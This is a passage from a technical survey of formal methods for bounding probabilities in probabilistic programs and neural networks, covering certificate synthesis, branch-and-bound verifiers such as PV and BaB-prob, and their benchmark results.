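The usual way to automate this step is to search only among functions of one form, as the polynomial method of Wang and colleagues does. Suppose our walk also stops when it reaches 0, and let V(x) = a + b·x. We need a + 10b ≥ 1 at the target. Since x falls by 0.2 per round on average, we also need b ≥ 0, and V(x) must be at least 0 for every x between 0 and 10. Under these constraints, we minimize a + 5b, the bound at the start.

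The condition "anywhere between 0 and 10" covers infinitely many values of x. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem on linear inequalities, replaces it with a finite one: a + b·x is non-negative on this range exactly when

a + b·x = λ₁·x + λ₂·(10 − x)

for some non-negative numbers λ₁ and λ₂. Comparing coefficients gives a = 10λ₂ and b = λ₁ − λ₂. All the conditions are now linear, and a linear programming solver can find the best values almost immediately. They are a = 0 and b = 0.1, which gives a bound of 0.5. For polynomials, theorems by Putinar and Handelman take the place of Farkas' lemma.

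How good the bound is depends on the form we chose. Each function below satisfies the conditions for the walk that stops at 0 or 10:

| Form | V(x) for x from 0 to 10 | Bound from x = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | x/10 | 0.500 |
| Two ReLU neurons | (ReLU(x) + ReLU(1.25x − 7))/15.5 | 0.323 |
| Quadratic | (x² + 3x)/130 | 0.308 |
| Exponential | 1.5ˣ⁻¹⁰ | 0.132 |
| Exponential with a constant | (1.5ˣ − 1)/(1.5¹⁰ − 1) | 0.116 |

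The last value is the true probability. A tool that searches only among lines will return 0.5, however good its solver is. Polynomials of higher degree get closer to the true probability, but they have more coefficients.

If the walk does not stop at 0, any sloped line becomes negative somewhere or rises on average, which leaves only the constant 1, and that is useless. Linear templates therefore require a description of the states the program can reach, and Abate and colleagues point out that polynomial templates even require a bounded region. Program analysis can sometimes find the region, but in their own comparison Abate and colleagues wrote it by hand for the linear method, starting from the loop's condition and sometimes adding an educated guess. The linear method therefore still relied on a human annotation, although a smaller one than V.

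### Moments and counted visits

Instead of looking for a supermartingale, some tools track moments, such as the mean and the variance. If our walk ignored both stopping points, its mean would fall by 0.2 and its variance would grow by 0.96 in each round. After 100 rounds the mean would be −15 and the variance 96, so by Cantelli's inequality the probability of being at 10 or higher would be at most 96/(96 + 25²) = 0.133. This bound applies only to round 100, not to the probability of ever reaching 10. *Caesar* lists several automatic tools that bound moments or running times, and notes that they often accept only restricted languages.

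In *Generating Functions Meet Occupation Measures*, Haase, Batz and colleagues (2026) instead use the average number of times a run reaches each state at the top of the loop. A run ends when it reaches a state there that violates the loop's condition, so it can reach such a state at most once. The average number of visits to that state is therefore the probability that the run ends in it.

Their example starts with x = 1 and c = 0 and continues while x = 1. Each round either sets x to 0 or adds 1 to c, with probability 1/2 each. The average number of visits to the state with x = 1 and c = k is 1/2ᵏ, and a run ends with c = k with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. These are infinitely many numbers, but a generating function, which stores them as the coefficients of a power series, compresses them into one fraction:

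(1 + 2X)/(2 − C).

In the expanded series, the coefficient of X·Cᵏ is the number of visits with x = 1 and c = k, and the terms without X describe the visits with x = 0.

To find the fraction, the tool starts from a template with unknown coefficients. The visits must equal the starting distribution plus what one round passes on from the states where the loop continues. This gives an equation between two fractions, and comparing coefficients turns it into a system that Z3 or a computer algebra package can try to solve. If a small template fails, the tool tries a larger one. Haase and colleagues argue that this search eventually reaches a suitable template if the loop has an invariant of this form. Setting X and C to 1 gives the total number of visits, which is 3 here. A finite total proves that the loop ends with probability 1, and the result is then the exact output distribution, whereas Diabolo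 gives only a bound.

The automation is incomplete because the tool must also check that no coefficient in the infinite series is negative. Whether an algorithm can decide this for every fraction is an open problem, so the tool uses simple tests that may reject a correct answer. Four small benchmarks took between 0.02 and 0.6 seconds with templates the tool had generated. But for an algorithm that turns coin tosses into a uniform number between 0 and N − 1, Haase and colleagues worked through the first few rounds themselves and designed a template to match. The language also restricts variables to non-negative whole numbers, and a loop's condition can compare a variable with a constant but not with another variable.

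### Training a network to be the proof

Abate and colleagues use a small neural network as the template for the certificate V. The network's output is a sum of ReLU neurons, so V can never be negative, and nobody has to supply a region to guarantee this. The programs under test describe unreliable hardware and moving robots.

The search alternates between two parts, a learner and a checker:

1. The learner draws sample states and trains V on them by gradient descent. It penalises target states where V is below 1, other states where V rises on average, and a large value of V at the start. The weights of these penalties are 10, 100,000 and 1, so a valid certificate counts for far more than a tight bound.
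2. Z3 searches all real-valued states, not only the samples, for one that violates a condition. A binary search finds the smallest bound that it can confirm.
3. If Z3 finds a counterexample, the learner adds it to the samples and training continues. If Z3 proves that none exists, the tool returns V and the bound.

This is counterexample-guided synthesis. To know whether V rises on average, the learner needs its expected value after one step. It can get a formula for this from PSI's symbolic algorithm, or it can run the program's loop body many times and take the mean. A poor estimate makes training less effective but doesn't endanger the result, since the check uses the exact formula. (The learner also works with a smoothed version of ReLU, and the checker with the real one.)

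Abate and colleagues ran 17 benchmarks ten times each and compared the average bounds with those of linear templates. These six are typical:

| Program | Linear template | Network, sampled steps | Network, exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| persist_2d | none found | 0.1026 | 0.1175 |
| cliff_crossing | 0.4546 | 0.0553 | 0.0591 |
| repulse100 | 0.0991 | 0.0288 | 0.0268 |
| repulse100_uniform | 0.0991 | 0.0344 | none found |
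| faulty_concave | 0.1819 | 0.1399 | 0.1356 |
| faulty_walk | 0.0121 | 0.0173 | 0.0166 |

On four of the 17 programs, no linear certificate exists, and only the networks produced a bound. On six others, the networks gave clearly better bounds than the linear method. The biggest gain was on cliff_crossing, in which a robot moves along a road beside a cliff. On the remaining seven, where the network had a single neuron, the linear bounds were as good or slightly better. At least eight of the ten runs succeeded on every program, except that training with the exact formula failed on repulse100_uniform because that formula contains jumps that gradient descent cannot follow.

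Training and checking the networks took between 6 seconds and about 4 minutes per program, while linear templates took less than half a second.

A better bound than the linear one can still be very far from the truth. In repulse100, a robot starts at 10 and in each round moves either 2 down or 1 up, with equal probability. It stops when it falls below 0, and we want to bound the probability that it ever gets past 100. As with the first walk, we can use a function whose average stays the same from round to round. Here it is 1.618ˣ, where x is the robot's position and 1.618 is the golden ratio, so the probability is at most 1.618⁻⁹¹, or roughly 10⁻¹⁹. The bound proved with the trained network is 0.027. The network has only three neurons, so its graph is a line with a few bends, which can't closely match an exponential over a range of 100.

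Larger networks could follow the curve more closely, but Z3 would have to handle every on-off pattern of their neurons as well as the program's arithmetic. None of the 17 certificates has more than four hidden neurons. Abate and colleagues leave open whether deeper networks would help and how far the method scales. If a trained network controls the system, the check has to cover that network too.

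### Certificates that may go below zero

Some properties concern an entire infinite run rather than whether the program reaches a target once. Examples are that x is at least 0 infinitely often, or that whenever x falls below −5 it later rises above 0. These are called ω-regular properties. The certificates in this part prove that a property holds with probability 1, and don't give a bound such as 0.9.

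A tool first translates the property into conditions on two sets of states, F and G. A run passes if it visits F only finitely often or G infinitely often. The certificate is a function that is never negative. It may change in any way in G. Outside G, it falls by a fixed amount on average at each visit to F and doesn't rise on average elsewhere. If a run kept visiting F without returning to G, the function would have to keep falling on average. Because it can't go below zero, such runs have probability 0.

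The ban on negative values often excludes the simplest certificate. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (Takisaka, Qing and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a loop without randomness that runs while x ≥ 0 and subtracts a growing number y from x in each round. The function x shows that the loop ends, since it falls by at least 1 per round, but the last subtraction can take it far below zero. The function max(x + 1, 0) is never negative, but it is not a polynomial, so a search through linear or polynomial templates will not find it.

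Dropping the ban on negative values altogether is unsound for probabilistic loops. Takisaka and colleagues recall a known counterexample that starts with x = 0 and y = 1. Each round adds 1 to y and then, with probability 1/2ʸ, sets x to −2ʸ, which ends the loop. On average x falls by exactly 1 per round, but the loop ends with probability at most 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2. The average keeps falling at this rate because the possible negative values become larger as they become less likely.

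The counterexample needs a branch whose probability changes with y, but many synthesis tools only accept constant probabilities. Takisaka and colleagues prove that, under restrictions of this kind, polynomial certificates may go negative outside F and G, provided that they then stay negative until the run next visits G. The random draws may come from any distribution with a bounded range. To prove this, they replace the negative values with zero and raise the result to a small fractional power, which turns the relaxed certificate into an ordinary one.

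Takisaka and colleagues tested this on 170 problems, made by adding random skips or random noise to existing programs. The strict method solved 88 and the relaxed one solved 122, a gain of 20.0 percentage points. A variant that forbids any rise outside F and G, even an unlucky one, solved 128, which is 23.5 points more than the strict method. The variant solved 12 problems that the plain relaxed method did not, although its conditions are stronger and so in theory it should never succeed where the plain method fails. They attribute this to Z3 running out of time on the plain method's more complicated formulas. They gave each call to Z3 20 seconds and each problem 30 minutes, and tried only polynomials of degree 2 and 3. Neither relaxed version solved the remaining 36 problems. Some of these may have a certificate that the templates exclude or that Z3 was too slow to find, so a user can conclude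 little about a program from a failure.

It is unclear whether a similar relaxation could help with probability bounds. The bound in that case is the certificate's value at the start, and the function x/5 − 1 above shows what can happen when it is negative.

### Could a language model supply the hint?

A language model seems well suited to guessing an invariant from the text of a program. If a model proposed c + 1 for the coin loop, Caesar would reject it, just as it does when a person writes it. In *Caesar*, using a language model this way is still only a plan. The automatic tools in this section get their candidates from linear programming, computer algebra, Z3 and gradient descent, and none of them uses a language model.

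How safe this would be depends on what the model is allowed to edit. A wrong invariant fails its check, but a weakened claim may pass, as the faulty sampling program did. If the model also chose the proof rules, it could pick an unsound combination, and someone would have to act on Caesar's warning.

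## How is the probability of a network's output bounded with certainty?

A trained network on its own applies a fixed list of layers and contains no loop, so a tool can reason about it without an invariant. The difficulty is that its neurons can be on or off in many combinations. The methods in this section take a fixed network with random inputs and bound the probability that its output has a given property. They compute bounds that hold for a whole region of inputs, so they don't have to go through the combinations one at a time.

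### Bounds from layer to layer

Bound propagation starts from limits on the inputs and computes limits for each layer in turn. The simplest version uses interval arithmetic. It calculates a neuron's smallest possible weighted sum from the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative weight. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the smallest and largest sums gives the range of the neuron's output. This method is fast, but its bounds are often loose because it doesn't account for neurons sharing inputs.

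Linear bound propagation keeps track of the shared inputs by enclosing each neuron between two linear functions instead of two numbers. The CROWN algorithm is a common version. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives a value t between l and u.

- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on and returns t.
- If u ≤ 0, it is off and returns 0.
- If l < 0 < u, its output lies below the line u(t − l)/(u − l) and above the line s·t, for any slope s between 0 and 1.

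The bounds lose precision only when a neuron could be either on or off. CROWN writes the network's output in terms of the last layer, replaces each neuron with one of its two linear bounds, and works backwards until only the inputs remain.

In the running example, x = ReLU(2z − 1) − ReLU(z − 2). Suppose z lies between 1 and 3. The first neuron is then always on and returns 2z − 1. The second receives a value between −1 and 1, so its output lies between z − 2 and (z − 1)/2. Subtracting gives

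1.5z − 0.5 ≤ x ≤ z + 1,

so x lies between 1 and 4, which is its true range. Interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [1, 5] and gets [0, 5].

### Cutting the inputs into boxes

A single pair of limits for all inputs rarely settles a question about probability. Branch and bound cuts the inputs into boxes, bounds the output on each box, and cuts the undecided boxes again. Here is the result of cutting the running example at 0, 1 and 2:

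| z | Probability | x, by intervals | x, by linear bounds | Is x ≤ 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 to 1 | 0.341 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | yes |
| 1 to 2 | 0.136 | [1, 3] | [1, 3] | undecided |
| above 2 | 0.023 | no limits | at least 3 | no, by linear bounds |

The two boxes marked "yes" give a lower bound of 0.8413. Subtracting the probability of the last box from 1 gives an upper bound of 0.9772.

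Both neurons are unbounded on the last box, so plain intervals fail there, as they did in the table for GuBPI. Linear bounds work because both neurons are on throughout the box, so x = z + 1, which is at least 3. With intervals alone, the upper bound would still be 1.

The next cut divides the undecided box at 1.5. For z between 1 and 1.5, x is at most 2, which raises the lower bound to 0.9332. Another cut divides the rest at 1.75. For z between 1.75 and 2, x is at least 2.5, which lowers the upper bound to 0.9599. Only the piece from 1.5 to 1.75 is still undecided, with a probability of 0.0267. Each further cut roughly halves this probability, and nine more bring it below 0.0001.

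### How PV chooses its cuts

PV, the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, automates this procedure, and its rules produce the cuts above. PV cuts at 0 if a range has no limits, at the larger of 2a and 1 if it runs from a to infinity, and at the midpoint if it is bounded. If an input is a category, such as a person's occupation, PV separates one category from the rest.

PV always works on the boxes with the highest probability, since settling them would tighten the bounds most. It processes many boxes at once to use parallel hardware. One of three rules determines which input to cut. LongestEdge cuts the widest side of the box. BaBSB tries a cut along every input, estimates the resulting bounds with fast interval arithmetic, and keeps the most promising cut. A mixed rule uses BaBSB but switches to LongestEdge at every k-th level of cuts.

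The bounds are certain only if PV can compute the probability of a box exactly. This is easy for independent inputs, where PV multiplies the probabilities that each input falls in its interval. PV can also do it for mixtures and for Bayesian networks, which describe dependent variables by a graph. For correlated normal inputs, there is in general no formula for the probability of a box, so PV writes the inputs as a linear function of independent normal variables and adds this function to the network as an extra first layer.

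Some questions combine several probabilities. In the hiring example from the first section, the acceptance rate of disadvantaged applicants must be at least 0.8 times that of advantaged ones. This ratio is

(p₁ · p₄)/(p₂ · p₃),

where p₁ is the probability that an applicant is disadvantaged and accepted, p₂ that an applicant is disadvantaged, p₃ that an applicant is advantaged and accepted, and p₄ that an applicant is advantaged. PV bounds all four in parallel and applies interval arithmetic to the formula. Suppose p₂ = p₄ = 0.5, p₁ lies in [0.18, 0.22] and p₃ lies in [0.20, 0.24]. The ratio then lies between 0.75 and 1.10, which doesn't settle the question. If further cuts narrow p₁ to [0.195, 0.205] and p₃ to [0.215, 0.225], the ratio is at least 0.866 and the network passes.

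### When PV is certain to finish

PV's bounds are sound whichever boxes it cuts, as long as the limits on the network's output are correct. Completeness needs more. Boetius and colleagues prove that PV eventually settles a question under these conditions:

- the quantity in question does not lie exactly on its threshold
- the output lands exactly on the border of the property with probability 0
- the limits on the output close in on a single value as a box shrinks to a point
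- PV sooner or later cuts every input and returns to every box with positive probability.

They call the restrictions on the problem mild, because a user can tighten a condition by a tiny amount ε to meet them. This can change the question, however. In the running example x is exactly 0 with probability 0.69, so the property x ≤ 0 breaks the condition about borders. Tightening it to x ≤ −ε gives a property that never holds, and the probability drops from 0.69 to 0. (PV can settle x ≤ 0 anyway, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.)

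CROWN meets the condition on shrinking boxes, even though its limits for part of a box can be looser than its limits for the whole box. Boetius and colleagues prove this by showing that CROWN's limits always lie within those of a simpler method, whose limits converge.

The published experiments use the BaBSB rule, which was the fastest in practice but which the completeness theorem does not cover. Users who want the theorem's guarantee can use the mixed rule, which performed about as well.

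### What PV has managed

PV's closest predecessor is FairSquare, a fairness verifier by Albarghouthi and colleagues. It also adds up the probabilities of boxes, but it finds them with a logical solver, which is slow. Boetius and colleagues ran both tools on FairSquare's benchmark, which tests three tiny networks for two kinds of fairness under three input distributions. PV solved four more problems than FairSquare within the 15-minute limit. On the problems both solved, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare.

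A harder test comes from ACAS Xu, a suite of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between crewless aircraft. Each has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. The question is how often a network violates a safety property when its inputs are uniformly distributed over a given region. ProVe_SLR, a tool by Marzari and colleagues, computes this rate exactly, so it gives a reference value:

| | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
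|---|---|---|---|
| PV after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| PV after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| PV after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact rate | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

The exact times come from a more powerful computer than the one that ran PV, a desktop without a graphics card. If a user only needs to know that network 4,9 fails in less than 2% of cases, running PV for one minute is enough. In 13 of 36 comparisons, PV's guaranteed upper bound was both tighter and faster to compute than a 99.9%-confidence bound from the sampling tool ε-ProVe.

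Another test perturbed only two inputs of one of these networks, by up to 5% of their range. PV took 21 seconds on average to bound the probability of one output class. An earlier tool, SpaceScanner, had a reported average of 33 minutes on better hardware.

Boetius and colleagues also built a benchmark to find PV's limits. The task is to verify whether a network that uses US census data to predict if a person earns more than $50,000 is fair to both sexes. The number of inputs ranges from one to eight. All the inputs are discrete, so one could instead run the network on every combination of values, which was faster than PV for up to three inputs. With eight inputs, there are 2.4 billion combinations. PV solved each problem with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes but did not finish the one with eight within an hour.

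The size of the network hardly affected PV's running time on this benchmark. With four inputs, PV took about as long for a layer of 10,000 neurons as for much smaller networks. This may not generalise. The shape of the border between "yes" and "no" determines how many boxes PV needs, and the larger networks were no better at the task, so they may well have learned a border that was just as simple.

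### Why the cost can explode

In the running example, the border between inputs that satisfy the property and inputs that violate it is a single point, z = 1.5, so only one box is undecided however finely we cut. With two inputs the border is usually a curve, and with d inputs it is a surface of dimension d − 1. Halving every side of the boxes then halves the undecided mass but multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2ᵈ⁻¹. This factor is 16 for five inputs, 256 for nine, and more than 10²³⁵ for the 784 pixels of a small image. Far fewer boxes may be needed if the border is flat along most inputs or passes through regions of low probability.

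The #P-hardness from the first section means that a cleverer way of cutting is unlikely to remove the problem altogether. It comes from the fact that a small network can check a logical formula. Take three fair coins a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)". The network

v = ReLU(1 − a − b) + ReLU(a − c)

adds 1 for each part of the formula that fails, so v = 0 exactly when the formula is true. This happens for four of the eight combinations, so P(v = 0) = 1/2. The same construction works for n coins and any number of such parts, and the number of solutions is then 2ⁿ times the probability. A tool that could quickly compute the probability for every network could therefore quickly count the solutions of every formula, and nobody knows how to do that.

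Bounding the probability can be as hard as computing it exactly. The probability here is a multiple of 1/2ⁿ, so any sound interval narrower than that would reveal the exact count. Wider intervals can take much less computation, which is why PV could give useful bounds for ACAS Xu long before ProVe_SLR had the exact rates. Continuous inputs are no easier in the worst case, since the hardness result also holds when they are uniformly distributed.

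### Splitting on neurons instead

Cutting along the inputs ignores the structure of the network. It is more natural to cut by whether a neuron is on or off, since the network becomes linear once we know which neurons are on. Boetius and colleagues call this a promising direction because the best non-probabilistic verifiers do it, but they note that the resulting regions are no longer boxes, so calculating their probabilities takes a lot of compute.

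*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) uses this approach. Its starting point resembles PROVEN, an earlier method by Weng and colleagues that does no splitting. PROVEN computes one pair of linear bounds for the whole input region. A linear function of normal inputs is itself normal, so the probability that it stays below a limit can be looked up in a table.

We can apply this to the running example for z between −3 and 3, which leaves out 0.3% of the probability. The first neuron receives a value between −7 and 5, so its upper line is (5z + 15)/6. The second neuron subtracts at least 0, so x ≤ (5z + 15)/6. The right-hand side is at most 2 when z ≤ −0.6, so the property holds with probability at least 0.27. This bound is sound but far below the true value of 0.933.

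BaB-prob improves the bound by splitting on the first neuron. If the neuron is off, x is at most 0. If it is on, x is at most 2z − 1, which is at most 2 for z up to 1.5. After this split, the lower bound on the probability is 0.933 and the upper bound is about 0.97. Once BaB-prob has also split on the second neuron, x is exactly linear in every branch and the two bounds are equal.

In deeper networks, the condition that a neuron is on is not linear in the inputs, so BaB-prob replaces it with linear bounds as well. For the lower limit on a branch's probability, it counts only the inputs that the bounds guarantee meet every condition. For the upper limit, it counts all inputs that the bounds don't rule out.

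A network has finitely many neurons, so after finitely many splits no uncertain neuron is left and the bounds are exact. Wang and Tsiotras use this to prove that BaB-prob is sound and complete for ReLU networks with bounded inputs. Unlike PV's theorem, theirs also covers the case where the true probability equals the threshold. But "finitely many" can mean up to 2ⁿ branches for n uncertain neurons, so the order of the splits matters. They test two rules:

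- The layer-by-layer rule always splits the earliest neuron that could be on or off. All neurons before it are already settled, so the condition on it is exactly linear.
- The scoring rule ranks neurons by how much a split should improve the bounds on the output. It then takes the best one whose linear bounds leave its state unclear for at most 1% of the input probability.

The layer-by-layer rule was better for fully connected networks, and the scoring rule was better for convolutional networks, which process images through small sliding filters and can have tens of thousands of neurons per layer. On convolutional networks, the scoring rule sometimes needed only a hundredth as many splits.

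The theorem assumes that each branch's exact probability is known. But each branch is a many-sided solid, and computing its probability takes too long in high dimensions, so the tool estimates it from 100,000 samples. The tool's published results are therefore statistical guarantees, although over 99.5% of them have a confidence above 99.99%.

### BaB-prob against PV, PROVEN and a semidefinite method

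Wang and Tsiotras add a little normal noise to an input and ask whether the network still gives the right answer with probability at least 0.95. Some of their networks classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and others come from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for network verifiers. Each tool had two minutes per problem. The table shows the share of problems it settled:

| Problems | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, layer by layer | BaB-prob, scoring |
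|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% |
| safenlp | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| collins_rul_cnn | 400–800 | 91.9% | 93.6% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 784 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 56.7% | 20.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 64 channels | 784 | 36.7% | 0% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| cifar100 | 3,072 | 49.0% | 7.0% | 52.0% | 57.0% |

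PV does best on ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs to cut but 300 neurons to split. With 30 inputs or more, BaB-prob does better, but its success rate falls as the networks grow. On the fully connected MNIST networks, its success rate with the layer-by-layer rule fell from 100% for two layers of 256 neurons to 56.7% for ten layers of 1,024.

Some problems with many inputs are easy. PROVEN settles 91.9% of the collins_rul_cnn problems without splitting, so the other tools' high scores there are little evidence of how well they split. The noise is also small. For MNIST, 99.7% of it lies within 0.02 of the original image, and in that region most neurons never switch between on and off. If the inputs varied over the whole range of a standard normal distribution, many more neurons could be either on or off.

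It may seem odd that PROVEN beats PV on several image problems, since PV can refine its bounds and PROVEN cannot. A likely reason is that PV counts a box only once the property holds everywhere in it, whereas PROVEN gets credit for the part of a region on the right side of its line. With 784 inputs, PV may not manage enough cuts to settle any box at all. (PROVEN's code is not public, so Wang and Tsiotras wrote their own version.)

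They also tested a method by Fazlyab and colleagues, which replaces each activation function with quadratic constraints and solves the resulting semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices. It ran out of memory on every problem from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. On toy networks, the largest with 16 inputs, it finished but confirmed none of the 49 true claims.

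### Using samples to choose the cuts

Another way to save boxes is to place the cuts near the border from the start. PV cuts a bounded range in the middle, wherever the border happens to be. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use random samples to find better places. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability and run the network on random points inside it.
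2. If some outputs are safe and others unsafe, draw more points and mostly keep those whose outputs are close to the border.
3. Fit a regression tree to the points. This is a standard statistical model that cuts a box along one input at a time so that the points in each part have similar outputs.
4. Use CROWN to check each of the resulting boxes, and mark it as safe, unsafe or undecided.

The safe and unsafe boxes are the "probabilistic hulls" of the title. The algorithm's bounds are certain even though it relies on samples, because it counts a box as safe or unsafe only if CROWN has proved it, and it calculates each box's probability with a formula for the normal distribution. An unlucky sample leads to badly placed cuts and more work.

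Li and colleagues compared their method with ProbStar, which follows sets of inputs through a ReLU network, on nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs. On every network, their method was faster, even without parallel computing, and left less probability mass undecided. The undecided mass ranged from 0.015 to 0.076 with their method and from 0.046 to 0.120 with ProbStar.

The results are more mixed for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. In the best case, the method left 0.079 of the probability undecided after 13 seconds, while ProbStar left 0.357 undecided after 117 seconds. In the worst case, the method left 0.65 undecided, so the interval is too wide to show much about how safe the controller is. This is partly because the theorem assumes that the algorithm runs until the total undecided probability falls below a chosen limit, but the experiments stopped once no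 single undecided box was above the limit. The limit was 0.001, so at least 650 undecided boxes must have remained in the worst case.

Li and colleagues also report that PV-style branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine ACAS Xu networks. They used plain LongestEdge cuts rather than BaBSB, so this doesn't show that their method beats PV at its best. A timeout also means only that the search had not met its stopping rule, and PV can report valid bounds at any time. A second comparison is more informative because it lists the bounds both methods reached within 30 minutes. It used versions of the networks with tanh, a smooth activation function that ProbStar cannot handle. The tree-guided cuts left less undecided mass on all nine and took less time.

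### How large the problems were

The published tests cover very different sizes:

| Method | Most inputs | Network | Does the guarantee depend on sampling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairSquare | 3 | one layer of 2 neurons | no |
| PV | 7 | one layer of 10 neurons | no |
| PV | 5 | six layers of 50 | no |
| Probabilistic hulls | 9 | five layers of 20 | no |
| BaB-prob | 3,072 | ten layers of 1,024 | yes, in the experiments |

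The PV rows come from its developers' own tests. The comparison by Wang and Tsiotras shows that PV can settle some problems with hundreds of inputs when the noise is small. The BaB-prob row is for classifiers of small colour photographs. BaB-prob settled all 30 problems for the largest fully connected network, again with little noise.

The table leaves out one approach, a general sound method that Morettin and colleagues propose. It is based on weighted model integration, which extends the weighted counting of the Dice language to continuous variables. Boetius and colleagues note that the proposal includes neither code nor run times.

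### When nobody knows the exact input distribution

All of these methods take the input distribution as given. People often estimate it from data or assume that the inputs are independent, and any mistake carries over to the bounds. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) derives bounds that hold for every distribution compatible with what the user knows.

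The simplest way to describe partial knowledge is a probability box, a pair of curves that enclose the cumulative distribution. The cumulative distribution gives the probability of a value at or below each point. Suppose we only know that z in the running example is normal with standard deviation 1 and a mean between −0.2 and 0.2. Then the probability that z ≤ 1.5, and therefore the probability that x ≤ 2, lies between 0.903 and 0.955. Finer cuts cannot narrow this interval, because its width comes from our ignorance about z.

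An interval belief structure stores more detail, as a list of intervals that each have a lowest and a highest probability. For the same z, the interval from 1 to 2 would have a probability between 0.10 and 0.18. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the bounds on some of them can tighten the bounds on others. For example, if two of three intervals have a probability of at most 0.3 each, the third must have a probability of at least 0.4.

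With several inputs, we also need to know how they depend on each other. A copula is a function that describes this dependence separately from the distributions of the individual inputs, and an imprecise copula is a pair of limits on that function. Suppose two inputs each lie in [0, 1] with probability 1/2 and in [1, 2] with probability 1/2. If they are independent, both lie in [1, 2] with probability 1/4. If we know nothing about their dependence, this probability could be anything from 0, when they are never both in [1, 2], to 1/2, when one is in [1, 2] whenever the other is. If a neuron adds the two inputs, this case gives the piece [2, 4] of its output, with a probability between 0 and 1/2.

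Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues carry both descriptions through the network one layer at a time, including the dependence between neurons that share inputs. Their bounds do not rely on sampling. But the rule for adding variables creates a piece for every combination of intervals, so a neuron with ten inputs, each described by ten intervals, produces 10¹⁰ pieces.

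## What happens when networks, random choices and program logic are mixed?

In theory, GuBPI can analyse networks, random choices and program logic together. Its language has recursion, continuous random numbers and observations, and it can express a ReLU network because such a network consists only of arithmetic and conditions. But each neuron can double the number of paths through the program, so networks of a useful size are far too large for GuBPI to analyse. Other tools handle larger networks by leaving out loops, observations or the inside of the network.

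### One language for a generator and a classifier

The methods for bounding a network's output need an input distribution, and nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of photographs. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, use a trained generator instead:

```
z = draw from N(0, 1)
x = g(z)
y = f(x)
```

Here g is the generator, f is the classifier under test, and z is a list of normally distributed random numbers. Programs in their language, pcat, can draw normally distributed numbers, multiply by fixed matrices, add constants, and branch. These operations are enough to express ReLU, convolutional and pooling layers, but pcat has no loops or `observe`.

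The property is about pairs of images. If the program runs twice and returns similar images x and x′, the classifier should treat them similarly:

P( ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k·‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Mangal and colleagues call this probabilistic Lipschitzness. An ordinary robustness proof covers the inputs near one image. They expect few trained networks to satisfy the inequality for every possible pair of inputs.

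Their algorithm, PROLIP, analyses one box of latent values at a time.

1. It uses interval arithmetic to find a box that contains every image g can make from these values.
2. For all images in that box, it computes lower and upper limits on each partial derivative of f.
3. It builds a matrix from the largest absolute values of these derivatives. The most that this matrix can stretch a vector is an upper bound on the k that the box needs.
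4. It squares the probability of the latent box, because both runs have to draw their z from it.

We can apply the second step to the two-neuron network from the first section, x = ReLU(2z − 1) − ReLU(z − 2), for z between 0 and 3. The first neuron has slope 0 or 2, and the second has slope 0 or 1. Subtracting the second range from the first puts the slope of x in [−1, 2], so the output changes at most twice as fast as z. This bound is exact, although the slope −1 never occurs because the second neuron is on only when the first is.

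Mangal and colleagues prove that PROLIP's result for a single box is sound, but proving the whole property requires many boxes, and they only sketch a search for this. The search adds up the squared probabilities of the boxes that pass and stops when the total reaches 1 − ε. They point out that this target can be impossible to reach. If only 20% of all pairs are similar, the total cannot exceed 0.2, even if the classifier treats every similar pair correctly.

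Another obstacle is that the total only includes pairs whose two latent values lie in the same box. If ten boxes with probability 0.1 each cover the whole latent space, two random draws share a box with probability 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Smaller boxes give better bounds on k but reduce the total further. The search would also have to analyse pairs of different boxes, and it would need an upper bound on how often two images are similar.

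The experiments measure PROLIP's running time on single boxes and do not attempt a full proof. The generators have 100 latent variables, and the boxes extend by 0.00001, 0.001 or 0.1 on each side of a random centre. Even the largest box contains both draws with a probability below 10⁻²¹⁹. The table shows the bounds on k:

| Half-width of the box | MNIST | CIFAR-10, small classifier | CIFAR-10, large classifier |
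|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 11–18 | 180,000–330,000 | 5.3–6.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.001 | 115 | 420,000 | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.1 | 115 | 420,000 | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ |

The bounds stop growing at 0.001, a thousandth of a latent variable's standard deviation. By then, the interval bounds on the generator's output cover the classifier's entire input space, so the result is a bound for the classifier alone.

Newer tools could lose less precision here. A generator followed by a classifier is a longer network with normally distributed inputs, so PV could in principle bound the probability of a property of y. PV's linear bounds are usually tighter than PROLIP's intervals. But PV would have to split the ranges of 100 latent variables, or 200 for a property of pairs.

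### Networks with random weights

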